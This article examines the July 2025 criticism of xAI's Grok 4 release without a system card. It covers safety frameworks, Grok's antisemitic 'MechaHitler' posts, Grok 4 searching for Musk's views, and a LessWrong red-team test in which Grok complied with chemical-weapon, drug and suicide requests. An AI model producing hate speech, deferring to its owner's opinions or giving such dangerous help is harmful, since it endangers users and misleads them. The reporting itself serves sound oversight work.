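# The 2025 public criticism of xAI's safety practices by OpenAI and Anthropic researchers

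## Safety reports, and what xAI had promised before July 2025

xAI is Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, and Grok is the name of both its chatbot and the language models that run it. In July 2025, days after Grok had posted antisemitic messages, xAI released a new model, Grok 4, without a system card, the safety report that other leading developers usually publish with a new model. Safety researchers at two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, criticised the company for this by name and in public. How much weight their complaint deserves depends partly on what such reports are good for, and partly on what xAI had itself undertaken to do.

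### What a system card is for

A system card is a report on an AI model's safety testing that the developer publishes with the model. Some companies, including xAI and Google, call it a "model card". A full card lists the tests and their results, describes the safeguards (measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals and filters on what users type) and lists the model's known faults.

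The contents of safety reports vary a good deal. The *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute graded seven AI developers, gives page counts for the cards for models from spring 2025. Anthropic's card for its Claude 4 models had 122 pages, including 36 on severe risks and 29 on matters like deception and hidden goals. OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini had about 31 pages, including 16 on severe risks, and Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had 17, including 8 on severe risks. Meta's card for Llama 4 Maverick had one page on severe risks, which contained no numbers.

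The severe-risk pages of a safety report rely on dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could give real help with serious harm, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic ran one as a controlled trial in which groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The difference between the groups' scores is an estimate of how much the model helps. The usual test for cyberattacks is a set of hacking puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden string. OpenAI tested o3 on a hundred of these.

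Results depend heavily on how a developer sets up the test. Anthropic and OpenAI both tested versions of their models without refusal training, because refusals make a model look less capable than it is. They also reported how many attempts the model got at a hacking challenge, which was thirty at Anthropic and twelve at OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute warns that small improvements in method can raise scores dramatically. Its lowest class of detail is for developers who only state that they ran evaluations, without naming the tests or explaining the methods. A company's unexplained assurance that it tested for dangerous capabilities therefore has limited value.

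Researchers, outside experts and policymakers use system cards to judge what a model can do and how dangerous it is, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. If tests show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer may need to add safeguards, and outsiders can press for those before release only if they have seen the results by then. The process worked roughly as intended for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic judged that the model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, put it under a stricter tier of protection, and described the new safeguards in a separate 25-page report.

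Even the best cards are weaker evidence than their length suggests. One of the six experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute complained that developers usually leave out the reasoning that connects a test to a risk. None of the seven companies graded had commissioned outsiders to verify its internal tests, so readers have to take the results on trust. xAI's critics were therefore asking for something fairly modest in July 2025.

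### How a safety framework differs

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which risks it tests for, which results are acceptable and what it does when they aren't. Unlike a system card, which covers an existing model, a framework applies mostly to future models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve published examples, including xAI's.

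Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety frameworks, describe what a good framework should contain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). A developer should identify the risks, analyse them against a stated limit, reduce them with safeguards and security, and settle who makes decisions and who checks them. The limit is the most risk the developer will accept, which it turns into pairs of measurable thresholds: if a model reaches a certain score on a test of dangerous ability, its safeguards must reach a certain level of effectiveness. If the developer can't make the safeguards that effective, it should stop developing or deploying the model until it can.

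Companies' actual frameworks fall well short of this. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them; the best, Anthropic's, got 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies hedged on decisions that would require a sacrifice, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". That vagueness makes system cards more important, since a card is often the only place an outsider can see whether a company applied its policy to a particular model.

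### Who had promised what

In July 2023, several leading AI companies made voluntary commitments at a meeting convened by the Biden White House. Nolan reports that they promised, among other things, to publish reports on every major public release more powerful than the state of the art, which comes close to promising system cards. xAI did not publicly join these commitments.

xAI did sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* lists it among the sixteen signatories, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*, the companies undertook to

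- assess the risks of their models at every stage of the models' life;
- set thresholds for the most severe risks, and explain how they would stay within them;
- refrain from developing or deploying a system if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks.

The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) required each company to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The law firm Freshfields understood this deadline to cover the details of the thresholds too. A company that later changed its approach had to explain why publicly. The signatories also committed to internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

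The Seoul text was partly a promise to publish system cards. By Nolan's description, signatories committed to disclose what a model can do and which uses are inappropriate, and to be open about risk assessments and their outcomes. Releasing a leading model without publishing any of that is hard to reconcile with the commitment. But on this description the signatories did not agree on a format or on publishing at release, which left xAI more room than the White House text left its competitors. Nobody could enforce either set of promises. The United States and the United Kingdom had still passed no law on frontier AI when the Future of Life Institute finished its index in July 2025.

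SaferAI released its first ratings on 2 October 2024, months after Seoul. *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024) reported that xAI finished last of six companies with 0 out of 5, while Anthropic led with 2.2. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said xAI scored zero because it had published so little about risk management, even though its model Grok 2 was already competing with ChatGPT. He hoped the score was temporary and that xAI would publish something within six months.

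### The draft framework of February 2025

xAI published an eight-page draft of its Risk Management Framework (RMF) on 10 February 2025, just about in time for the French summit. The draft covers two categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control.

On malicious use, xAI concentrated on requests where it could foresee a real risk that someone would kill more than a hundred people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, with weapons of mass destruction or through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It named six tests it might use to measure that risk and gave an example threshold for each, next to a reference score:

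| Test | What it measures | Example threshold | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology lab skills | 15% | 22.1% for expert virologists; 35.4% for the best models of January 2025 |
| WMDP-Bio | Proxies for hazardous biosecurity knowledge | 65% | 82.2% for GPT-4 |
| ProtocolQA | Repairing faulty biology protocols | 50% | 79% for human experts |
| BioLP-bench | Debugging modified lab protocols | 20% | 38.4% for the average expert |
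| Cybench | Professional-level hacking challenges | 30% | 35% for the leading model of 2024 |
| WMDP-Cyber | Proxies for hazardous cybersecurity knowledge | 50% | 55.3% for GPT-4 |

Existing models already exceeded the thresholds on four of the six. xAI also wrote that safeguards are adequate only if Grok's performance is within the thresholds, so it probably meant to test Grok with its refusals switched on, though the draft is not explicit about this. A model that declines virology questions will score low on a virology test. That score is evidence that the refusals work on the test questions, but not evidence about what Grok could do for someone who gets around them, which is why OpenAI and Anthropic test without refusals.

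xAI had less to offer on loss of control, and conceded that its plans there were not fully developed. One proposed test was MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model states when asked neutrally with what it states under pressure to lie. The example limit was lying less than 50% of the time, which is lenient. The other proposal was a set of tests of whether a model favours outcomes that give it more power or spread AIs similar to itself, and whether it resists changes to its values. One of the draft's sample cut-offs for these tests was that the correlation between what the model prefers and how much coercive power it gains should be below zero.

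All these numbers are illustrations. The draft's tables give each threshold as a placeholder such as "X%", with an example figure after "e.g.", and xAI wrote that it would choose the benchmarks and set the malicious-use thresholds in a future version. If Freshfields had the Seoul deadline right, the draft did not meet it. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracks the companies' promises, similarly found in a press release of 19 February 2025 that xAI and most of the other sixteen signatories, including Meta and Mistral, had not kept every part of the Seoul promise.

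The draft's few firmer statements are that xAI would have internal and external red teams attack Grok's safeguards, and that it intended to run the listed benchmarks on future models before releasing them to the public. The draft is much more cautious about publication. The closest thing to a system card is the sharing of benchmark results "with relevant audiences" after major releases, which is on a list of things xAI "may publish". xAI also left itself the option to release a model that exceeded a threshold if the benefits outweighed the risks, for example a model with strong hacking skills that would help defenders more than attackers. In the 20 February copy, xAI added another exception that let Grok answer otherwise dangerous requests if the information was easy to find, for instance through an internet search.

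The draft's biggest limit is in its opening paragraph, where xAI wrote that it expected the framework to apply only to future models "not currently in development". That excluded every version of Grok already on the market and any that xAI's engineers had begun work on by February 2025. Only xAI could know whether Grok 4 was among these. If it was, then on a literal reading the company could have released it five months later without violating the draft, though a safety policy that skips the next model seems to have little purpose.

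### The missed deadline and the second rating

The same paragraph contains the only promise with a deadline, which was to publish an updated version within three months. xAI missed that deadline on 10 May 2025. The Midas Project pointed this out, and Çelebi (2025) reported it four days later in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. xAI published the final version on 20 August, more than three months late and after the July criticism.

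SaferAI therefore graded xAI on the February draft in its second round of ratings, published on 17 July 2025, after Grok 4's release. TIME reported that xAI scored 18%, behind Anthropic (35%), OpenAI (33%), Meta (22%) and Google DeepMind (20%). No company was rated above "weak". xAI's rise from zero is not a clean measure of progress, because the method had become more detailed since October 2024 and most of the increase probably came from xAI now having a document to grade. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes the scale as 65 criteria, each scored from 0% if the company's framework doesn't address it to 100% for exemplary measures.

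xAI's overall score of 18% was close to Google's 20%, but xAI did much worse than the other companies on identifying risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) lists scores of 5% for xAI and between 17% and 33% for the other four. xAI scored zero for publishing risk models, which are detailed accounts of how a danger would lead to actual harm, while Meta scored 90%. SaferAI grades what companies document, so a company that tested carefully but wrote little down would still score low.

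Nolan found that xAI had released Grok 4 and earlier versions of Grok without publicly disclosing safety tests. The clearest case is Grok 3, the company's flagship in the spring of 2025. The Future of Life Institute searched until 24 June and found no model card for it, no dangerous capability evaluations and no safety results in the announcement. Google and OpenAI also drew criticism that year for publishing model cards late, but they did publish them. xAI answered the institute's survey, which Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not, and said it had commissioned no independent testing of Grok 3 for dangerous capabilities before release. The institute's reviewers, who finished grading on 9 July, gave xAI a C+ for sharing information, partly because it publishes Grok's system prompts (the standing instructions a developer puts before every conversation). They gave it an F for risk assessment,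 with a score of zero.

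## Grok's antisemitic posts and the launch of Grok 4, July 2025

On 8 July 2025, the Grok account on X, Musk's social network, which replies publicly to anyone who tags it, wrote antisemitic posts. The following evening, xAI released Grok 4, a new model and a separate system from the account. The complaint about the missing system card concerns Grok 4, which had faults of its own.

### The posts of 8 July

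Musk had been unhappy with Grok's politics for weeks. When the bot correctly answered that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016, he accused it of "parroting legacy media". On 21 June he asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train Grok on. The replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*).

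On Friday 4 July Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". xAI then added two instructions to Grok's published system prompt. Grok was to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) dates the change to Sunday, but an outside programmer interviewed in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) put it on Monday. By Tuesday morning users were complaining that Grok had moved to the right. It had told one that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental".

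Tuesday's posts were much worse. A troll account using the surname Steinberg had appeared to celebrate the deaths of children in the Texas floods, and Grok linked the surname to the account's politics with the phrase "every damn time", an antisemitic meme. According to CBS News, a user then asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with "this problem", and Grok named Adolf Hitler. In a follow-up, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps. It called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character, and wrote violent rape narratives when users asked for them. Grok also insulted a leading Polish politician and threatened the Turkish president, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk’s xAI deletes antisemitic Grok posts* (2025).

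Users provoked much of this. NPR describes neo-Nazi accounts goading Grok into recommending a second Holocaust. But Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that Grok made some of the Nazi references without any prompting. Grok gave the Hitler answer after only one leading question.

By Tuesday afternoon the account had stopped replying in text. It posted only images for a while, then stopped those too. At around 6 p.m. Eastern time it posted that the praise of Hitler was "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration" and that "as Grok 3" it condemned Nazism. About an hour later xAI wrote on the same account that it was removing the posts and had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Gold reported in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that the private version of the chatbot stayed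 online throughout.

Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission. The Anti-Defamation League, which had defended Musk earlier that year, called the update "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic". 404 Media later reported that a planned partnership between xAI and the US government had fallen apart because of the posts. X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, resigned on Wednesday morning without giving a reason.

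### The launch of Grok 4

xAI had planned to release Grok 4 that Wednesday and went ahead. Late in the evening of 9 July Musk and several xAI researchers presented it in an hour-long livestream, in which the model solved an advanced maths problem and estimated the odds for the World Series. Musk rated it smarter than almost all graduate students, then "Ph.D. level in everything", and a minute later better than that. Nobody on the stream mentioned the previous day's posts, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"*. Musk had dealt with them earlier that day in a post on X, where he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please".

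xAI's boasts about Grok 4 had some basis. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 73 on its intelligence index, ahead of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 70 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 64. By this measure, Grok 4 was in the same class as the models for which xAI's competitors had published model cards that spring. Willison (2025), a software developer, pointed out in his review *Grok 4* the day after the launch that it had no model card, and he couldn't find a written version of xAI's benchmark results either. Anyone could use the model for $30 a month, or pay $300 for a "Heavy" version that runs several copies on a problem at once.

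### xAI's apology and the cause it gave

xAI apologised on Grok's account in the night of 11 to 12 July for "the horrific behavior that many experienced", and switched the bot's public replies back on.

xAI traced the posts to a code update made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update affected a step before the model writes anything, and it mistakenly put a set of retired instructions back into the bot's input. The change was live for 16 hours, until about 6 p.m. Eastern time on 8 July, which fits when the account disowned its posts.

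To find out which instructions had done the damage, xAI ran what engineers call ablations. They take out one part of a system at a time, here a line of the prompt, and check whether the bad behaviour stops. xAI named three lines as the culprits:

- one told Grok that it tells it like it is and is not afraid to offend people who are politically correct;
- one told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply;
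- one told it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging.

In rough terms, these lines together led Grok to read the thread it had been tagged in and continue in the same tone, even if the thread already contained hate speech. The instruction to be engaging outweighed whatever training it had to decline. xAI said the lines steered Grok to "ignore its core values in certain circumstances".

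Willison noticed that none of the three lines was in the system prompt xAI had published. Until then, he and other outsiders had suspected the two lines added over the weekend, because they could see those. xAI therefore deserves somewhat less credit for publishing its prompts than the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had given it. xAI responded by deleting the old code and publishing the new prompt.

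Several people doubted that a few lines in the system prompt could have caused the posts. The developer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, objected that nobody can push other companies' models into Nazism with a tweak to the system prompt. If a tweak was enough for Grok, he argued, xAI must have been much looser about safety when it built the model. In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, Read thought a badly worded prompt and new training data were probably both involved. The software engineer Sean Goedecke suspected the training stage in which human ratings shape a model's answers. On 12 July, Musk complained in a post reproduced by Maginative (2025) that he had spent hours on the system prompt but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He may have meant the general difficulty of steering Grok's politics, but the remark is hard to reconcile with an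 explanation based on three lines of text.

Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that a single sentence in a prompt can fundamentally change how these systems respond. The New York Times tested Grok under successive versions of its prompt. According to The Decoder, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions by 11 July, though it still leaned left on topics like abortion and discrimination. This suggests that a prompt can shift a model's answers somewhat but can't easily override its training.

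xAI's account and Bicking's objection can both be right. The reports from 8 July concern the public account and not the private chatbot, so something in the setup on X probably did set the posts off. But the three lines are fairly mild, and a well-trained model would more likely have become rude than praised Hitler. Only xAI could rerun the ablations, and it published its conclusions without the results.

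It is unclear which model wrote the posts. Wyatt Walls, who tests language models, suspected that xAI had put Grok 4 on X before announcing it. According to Read, his evidence was that the account had answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as if it were Musk, and that Grok 4 also turned out to defer to Musk. Nobody has confirmed his suspicion. The account called itself Grok 3, which suggests otherwise, but language models are unreliable about their own version.

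### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

Within a day of the launch, users discovered that Grok 4 tended to look up Musk's views before answering. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes buying a subscription and reproducing the behavior on his first attempt. He asked the model whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and told it to answer in one word. Grok's reasoning summary showed that it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, on the grounds that his stance "could provide context, given his influence". It then answered "Israel".

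The behaviour wasn't consistent. In another user's run, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, it gave a long comparison with a table despite the one-word limit. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) lists searches for Musk's views on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but none for a question about the best type of mango.

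Willison doubted that xAI had told Grok to defer to Musk. When he asked Grok for its system prompt, neither the text it gave him nor the instructions for its search tool mentioned Musk. He guessed that Grok had inferred that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and so looked up Musk when asked for its opinion. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. A hidden instruction looks unlikely, though training, which outsiders can't inspect, may have had some influence.

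Willison also found that Grok 4's prompt still contained the line about politically incorrect claims, which xAI had removed from the X bot's prompt on 8 July.

The other fault resulted directly from the posts. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found the viral jokes about Grok's X account, and answered "MechaHitler".

xAI's first response, which The Decoder dates to 13 July, was a note in the system prompt. It described taking preferences from the developers' public statements as not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and promised a fix to the underlying model. On 15 July xAI changed the instructions themselves. Grok's answers now had to come from its "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A second addition, which Willison also reproduces, told the model not to trust outside sources about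 its own identity and to avoid searching for them. These were quick patches to the prompt, the same layer that had just failed on X, and the promised fix to the model was still to come.

### The test posted on LessWrong

A more serious complaint about Grok 4 came from a first-time poster on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. On 10 and 11 July, the poster asked the model for things it should refuse and wrote up the answers as *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025).

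The tester used a deliberately crude method, mostly just asking for harmful material and at most adding a feeble excuse about the purpose. Testers trying to get past a model's refusals usually invent role-play scenarios or escalate gradually over a long conversation. The requests covered chemical weapons, an illegal drug, a nuclear device, a dangerous pathogen, terrorist propaganda and suicide. Grok complied in every category. In its displayed reasoning, it often identified a request as dangerous or illegal, but it answered anyway. The tester concluded that the model could recognise harmful requests perfectly well and that nothing was making it decline them.

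The post is good evidence only that, in these conversations, Grok 4 failed to refuse plain requests that anyone with a $30 subscription could make. Other people could check this cheaply, and by 15 July xAI had added keyword filters for some of these topics, which suggests the company thought the problem was real.

The test supports only limited conclusions. The tester did not report how many attempts each answer took or how often Grok refused, and did not try the same requests on any other company's model. No expert checked whether the instructions would work or whether they went beyond what a search engine turns up, and xAI's February draft had allowed Grok to give easily found information. The test therefore measured refusals and not dangerous capabilities, which would take something like Anthropic's bioweapon trial. The tester also made two claims that went beyond the evidence. The first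 was that nothing would stop Grok from helping with advanced biological weapons, which the tester had not tried. The second was that xAI had done little testing before release, but xAI might have tested the model, seen the same results and released it anyway.

Some readers on the forum questioned whether refusals matter much. One commenter argued that the risk of an AI disempowering humanity depends on its capabilities and has almost nothing to do with whether it says ugly things, and called worrying about ugly outputs "brand safety". Another replied that the failure to refuse still showed negligence compared with other developers. The tester mostly agreed with the first commenter about today's models and thought self-harm the most pressing danger, but added that missing refusals could matter a great deal later if companies like xAI don't publish dangerous capability evaluations. If risk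 depends on capability, the missing test results are probably a bigger problem than the missing refusals, because without them outsiders can't tell how capable the model is in the areas that matter.

### The companions

In mid-July xAI added "companions" to Grok, characters that subscribers can talk to. 404 Media describes the best known, Ani, as the "flagship romantic anime girl". Grok's website later exposed the prompts behind Ani and other personas, one of which instructed the model to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. xAI had still not published a safety report on Grok 4 when the companions appeared. By then criticism of xAI had moved beyond the antisemitic posts, and the blogger Zvi (2025) used the heading "Worse Than MechaHitler" in *AI #125* for his summary of what people at other AI companies were saying about xAI.

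## What the OpenAI and Anthropic researchers said, and the replies

The criticism that drew the most attention came from two researchers on X, Musk's network. Samuel Marks, who researches AI safety at Anthropic, seems to have posted first. KnowTechie's *Top AI researchers warn against xAI's 'reckless' safety culture* links to his post, whose ID number encodes a posting date of 13 July 2025. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work on safety at OpenAI, posted a longer thread on 15 July. TechCrunch then ran an article about researchers at other companies criticizing xAI, and other outlets followed.

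### The charges

Marks's main complaint was that xAI had launched Grok 4 "without any documentation of their safety testing", which he called reckless and a break with what other major developers do. According to Nolan, Marks also cited Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions as a worrying behaviour that xAI had not documented. The example was apt because developers list a model's known faults in its system card. Either xAI had noticed the searches before launch and told nobody, or it had missed a behaviour in testing that Willison reproduced on his first attempt.

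Barak made broader criticisms in a thread that Zvi reproduces. He expressed some appreciation for xAI's scientists and engineers, then called the company's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". He considered "MechaHitler" the smallest of the problems, though he could hardly believe he was writing that.

Barak's first charge was that Grok 4 had no system card and that xAI had given no information about any safety tests or dangerous capability evaluations. Both claims were true, and anyone could check them. Willison, who works for neither company, had already noticed the missing card. Barak added that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all publish a model card with at least some evaluations. That is correct, but it is a low standard, since Meta's Llama 4 card barely touched on severe risks.

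Barak also thought it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training, since Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods. He gave no source, but he may have been relying on the anonymous tester on LessWrong, who had tried these categories among others a few days earlier. xAI had added keyword filters by then, but the tester found that they blocked only some queries and stopped none of the methods in the original post.

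Barak also compared Grok with R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He wrote that R1 is easy to jailbreak (to trick out of its refusals), but at least it sometimes needs jailbreaking. The LessWrong test lacked this kind of comparison with another company's model, though Barak gave no figures for his. He added that xAI, unlike DeepSeek, doesn't release its model openly. He presumably meant that DeepSeek has an excuse, because anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, whereas Grok runs on xAI's servers and xAI can add protections at any time.

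LessWrong uses language models to screen posts from new accounts for spam, and one of the people who run the site mentioned that OpenAI's system had refused to process the post about Grok, flagging it as a possible violation of OpenAI's usage policy. As a small point of comparison with Grok, the refusal shows that OpenAI had a filter on such topics, but not how hard the filter is to get around. The filter also blocked a harmless spam check.

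The last charge was about xAI's companions, such as the anime character Ani. Barak wrote that they take "the worst issues we currently have" with emotional dependence and try to amplify them. Marks's quoted posts don't mention companions, perhaps because xAI introduced them around the time he wrote the posts.

This is the least documented of the four charges. Ani had been out for only days, and nobody had data on how the character affected its users, so critics based their arguments on its design and what xAI had shown of its plans. The company had advertised for a "Waifu Engineer" (a waifu is a fictional girlfriend, in anime fans' slang), and Musk had announced that customisable companions were coming. This is good evidence that xAI wanted the product to grow, but Barak offered nothing to support the allegation that it intended to make people dependent. The charge also differs in kind from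 the others, since a system card could have reported tests on emotional dependence but would not have made the product safer for a lonely user.

### Critics who work for competitors

Barak wrote in his first sentence that he had not wanted to post about Grok's safety because he works at a competitor. He insisted twice that the matter was "not about competition" and argued that every other leading developer, including companies that compete with OpenAI, does what he was asking of xAI. He also wrote that he didn't want Grok to fail, and that people who think things must get worse before they get better "usually deliver on only half of that equation".

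Barak still had a conflict of interest after declaring it. OpenAI sells a competing chatbot, and Grok 4 had just outscored OpenAI's o3 on Artificial Analysis's index. The conflict matters less for his criticism of the missing card and test results, because readers could check those omissions themselves. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that doesn't sell a chatbot, faulted xAI for the same omissions with Grok 3 in its July index. The conflict matters more for Barak's unsupported comparison with DeepSeek and for what he chose to leave out.

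He listed OpenAI among the companies that meet the standard and noted that he works there, but he didn't mention that OpenAI had itself released models before publishing their system cards. Marks did mention it. Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal* that Marks conceded that OpenAI and Google both "have issues" with safety evaluations, then argued that they at least do something to assess safety before deployment and write down what they find. The concession was fair to xAI, but it was also easy for an Anthropic employee to make, since OpenAI and Google compete with Anthropic.

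Barak also implicitly conceded problems at OpenAI and across the industry. The "we" in his sentence on emotional dependence includes OpenAI, which did have the problem. The LessWrong tester used the name "4o syndrome", after OpenAI's GPT-4o, for the psychological spirals that chatbots draw users into. Barak also wrote that the industry will be badly prepared for bigger risks unless it gets into the habit of testing and disclosure now.

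Zvi's column that week also included an account of OpenAI by Calvin French-Owen, who had just left the company after a year. He wrote that many people there work on safety, mostly on practical risks like abuse, self-harm and bioweapons, with less focus on theoretical ones such as AI systems seeking power. Most of this work goes unpublished, he wrote, and OpenAI "really should do more to get it out there". So one of the critics' own companies was also keeping much of its safety work private, though the difference is still large, because OpenAI publishes system cards and xAI had published none. In the same week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of an open model for more safety tests.

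Nothing suggests that the two men spoke for their employers. Both wrote in their own names, and Barak said he had personally been reluctant to post his thread. Neither Nolan nor Al-Sibai quotes an official comment from OpenAI or Anthropic, so Al-Sibai's headline, which describes the companies themselves as horrified, goes further than her article. Still, an employee who criticizes a competitor runs less risk at work than one who criticizes his own company, so the posts aren't strong evidence that either man would have been equally blunt about his own employer.

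Marks's later statements count against the idea that he worries about safety only when a competitor is at fault, although they came fourteen months after the Grok posts. In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning about the whole industry. Fortune (2026) reported that Marks, by then the leader of Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, was one of two current employees who publicly confirmed some of Coxon's claims. Marks wrote that AI developers, which include Anthropic, "believe their technology could cause human extinction".

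Some replies to Barak were plain abuse. Zvi quoted one that called him "emblematic of the terminal rot of western civilization", and was amazed that such a minimal request could provoke this. Zvi praised Barak for speaking up but thought him far too generous, because he considers the practices Barak was recommending, including OpenAI's, necessary but clearly insufficient.

### What xAI answered

xAI did not answer the charge about the system card. Nolan, who reports for Fortune, asked whether a card for Grok 4 existed or would come out, and got no response. The company wasn't silent in general that week. On 15 July, the day of Barak's thread, it publicly explained Grok 4's surname answers and its searches for Musk's views. One member of its safety staff, Vincent Stark, also talked briefly with the LessWrong tester, who reported on 16 July that no further protections seemed to have followed.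 xAI was evidently willing to discuss faults that users had already found, but it kept quiet about what its own tests had found.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI on safety, gave the closest thing to an official reply. He wrote on X that the claim that xAI had run no dangerous capability evaluations was "false", but he gave no results.

Hendrycks was denying something that Barak hadn't claimed, since Barak had written only that there was no information about such tests. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, went further, writing on LessWrong that xAI "didn't do any dangerous capability evals", though he said this was his understanding. Marks's wording fell somewhere in between. After crediting Google and OpenAI with assessing safety and documenting the findings, he wrote, "xAI does not." Strictly speaking, this is true of a company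 that tests but doesn't document the results, but most readers would have taken it to mean that xAI hadn't tested. Marks doesn't seem to have been sure of that, because in another post he wondered which evaluations xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards.

There were therefore two claims in circulation, which the coverage tended to blur:

| Claim | Status in July 2025 |
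|---|---|
| xAI had documented no safety testing of Grok 4 | True. Nobody at xAI disputed it. |
| xAI had done no safety testing of Grok 4 | Disputed. Hendrycks denied it for dangerous capabilities, without details. |

Hendrycks was in a position to know, and he was probably right that xAI had run some tests. Its February draft had named six benchmarks for biological and cyber risks, and several of these are sets of questions that a developer can put to a model quickly and cheaply. But outsiders had only his word, and as an adviser to the company he too had a stake in the answer. He didn't say which tests xAI had run, how Grok 4 had scored, or whether xAI had first switched off the model's refusals, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The LessWrong test couldn't settle the matter either, since it had measured only refusals.

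Al-Sibai concluded that without a model card it doesn't much matter whether xAI had tested. That is about right for outsiders, but it matters a good deal for the company, because testing at least lets a developer act on bad results it otherwise wouldn't discover until users did.

If Hendrycks was right that xAI had tested its models, the criticism is not much weaker. At Seoul, xAI had promised to assess its models' risks and to be open about the results. If it ran tests but published nothing, it kept the first promise but broke the second, unless it meant to publish later. Hendrycks's denial answered the charge that xAI had not tested its models, but it also implied that xAI had results it could have shared.

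Grok 4's training gave a further reason to want those results. One LessWrong commenter noticed that the opening slide of the Grok 4 livestream seemed to claim that xAI had used as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it practises on problems and gets rewards for good answers. The commenter believed no developer had claimed such a high ratio before, so Grok 4 was plausibly a new kind of model whose safety properties would be unusually useful to study. The slide was ambiguous, though. The commenter thought it compared chip time, and that reinforcement learning might have involved only a fifth as much calculation as pretraining because it uses chips less efficiently. Even so, results from older models would have been a poorer guide to Grok 4 than usual.

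### Whether a missing safety report matters

Barak and Marks assumed that a missing safety report is a serious matter. Stein-Perlman's comment started an argument about whether it is, among people who worry about catastrophic risk at least as much as Barak and Marks do.

Beyond the missing tests, he thought that xAI had no real safety plan, even though Grok 4 was plausibly the best model in the world. He said the February draft was unusually poor in detail, the promised update was overdue, and as far as he could tell xAI was doing nothing else about catastrophic risk. He called this shameful, and said he rarely criticises xAI only because it does so little that he could write about. He still thought it was great for some safety researchers to work there, because xAI is bad at safety and likely to be among the first to build very powerful AI.

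Another commenter replied that he was judging xAI by the wrong standard, and that companies should be judged on whether they push for serious regulation and talk openly about the chance of catastrophe. The commenter argued that safety frameworks and test results tell outsiders hardly anything new. In the commenter's view, no current framework commits a company to stopping if the risks get too high, and many are "safety washing", written to confuse people about the dangers, so a company that publishes less of this material may even be doing slightly less harm. The commenter thought xAI would be messing up less than OpenAI if it did no lobbying at all, and that calling for weighty regulation, as Musk had done in the past, would count for more than any system card.

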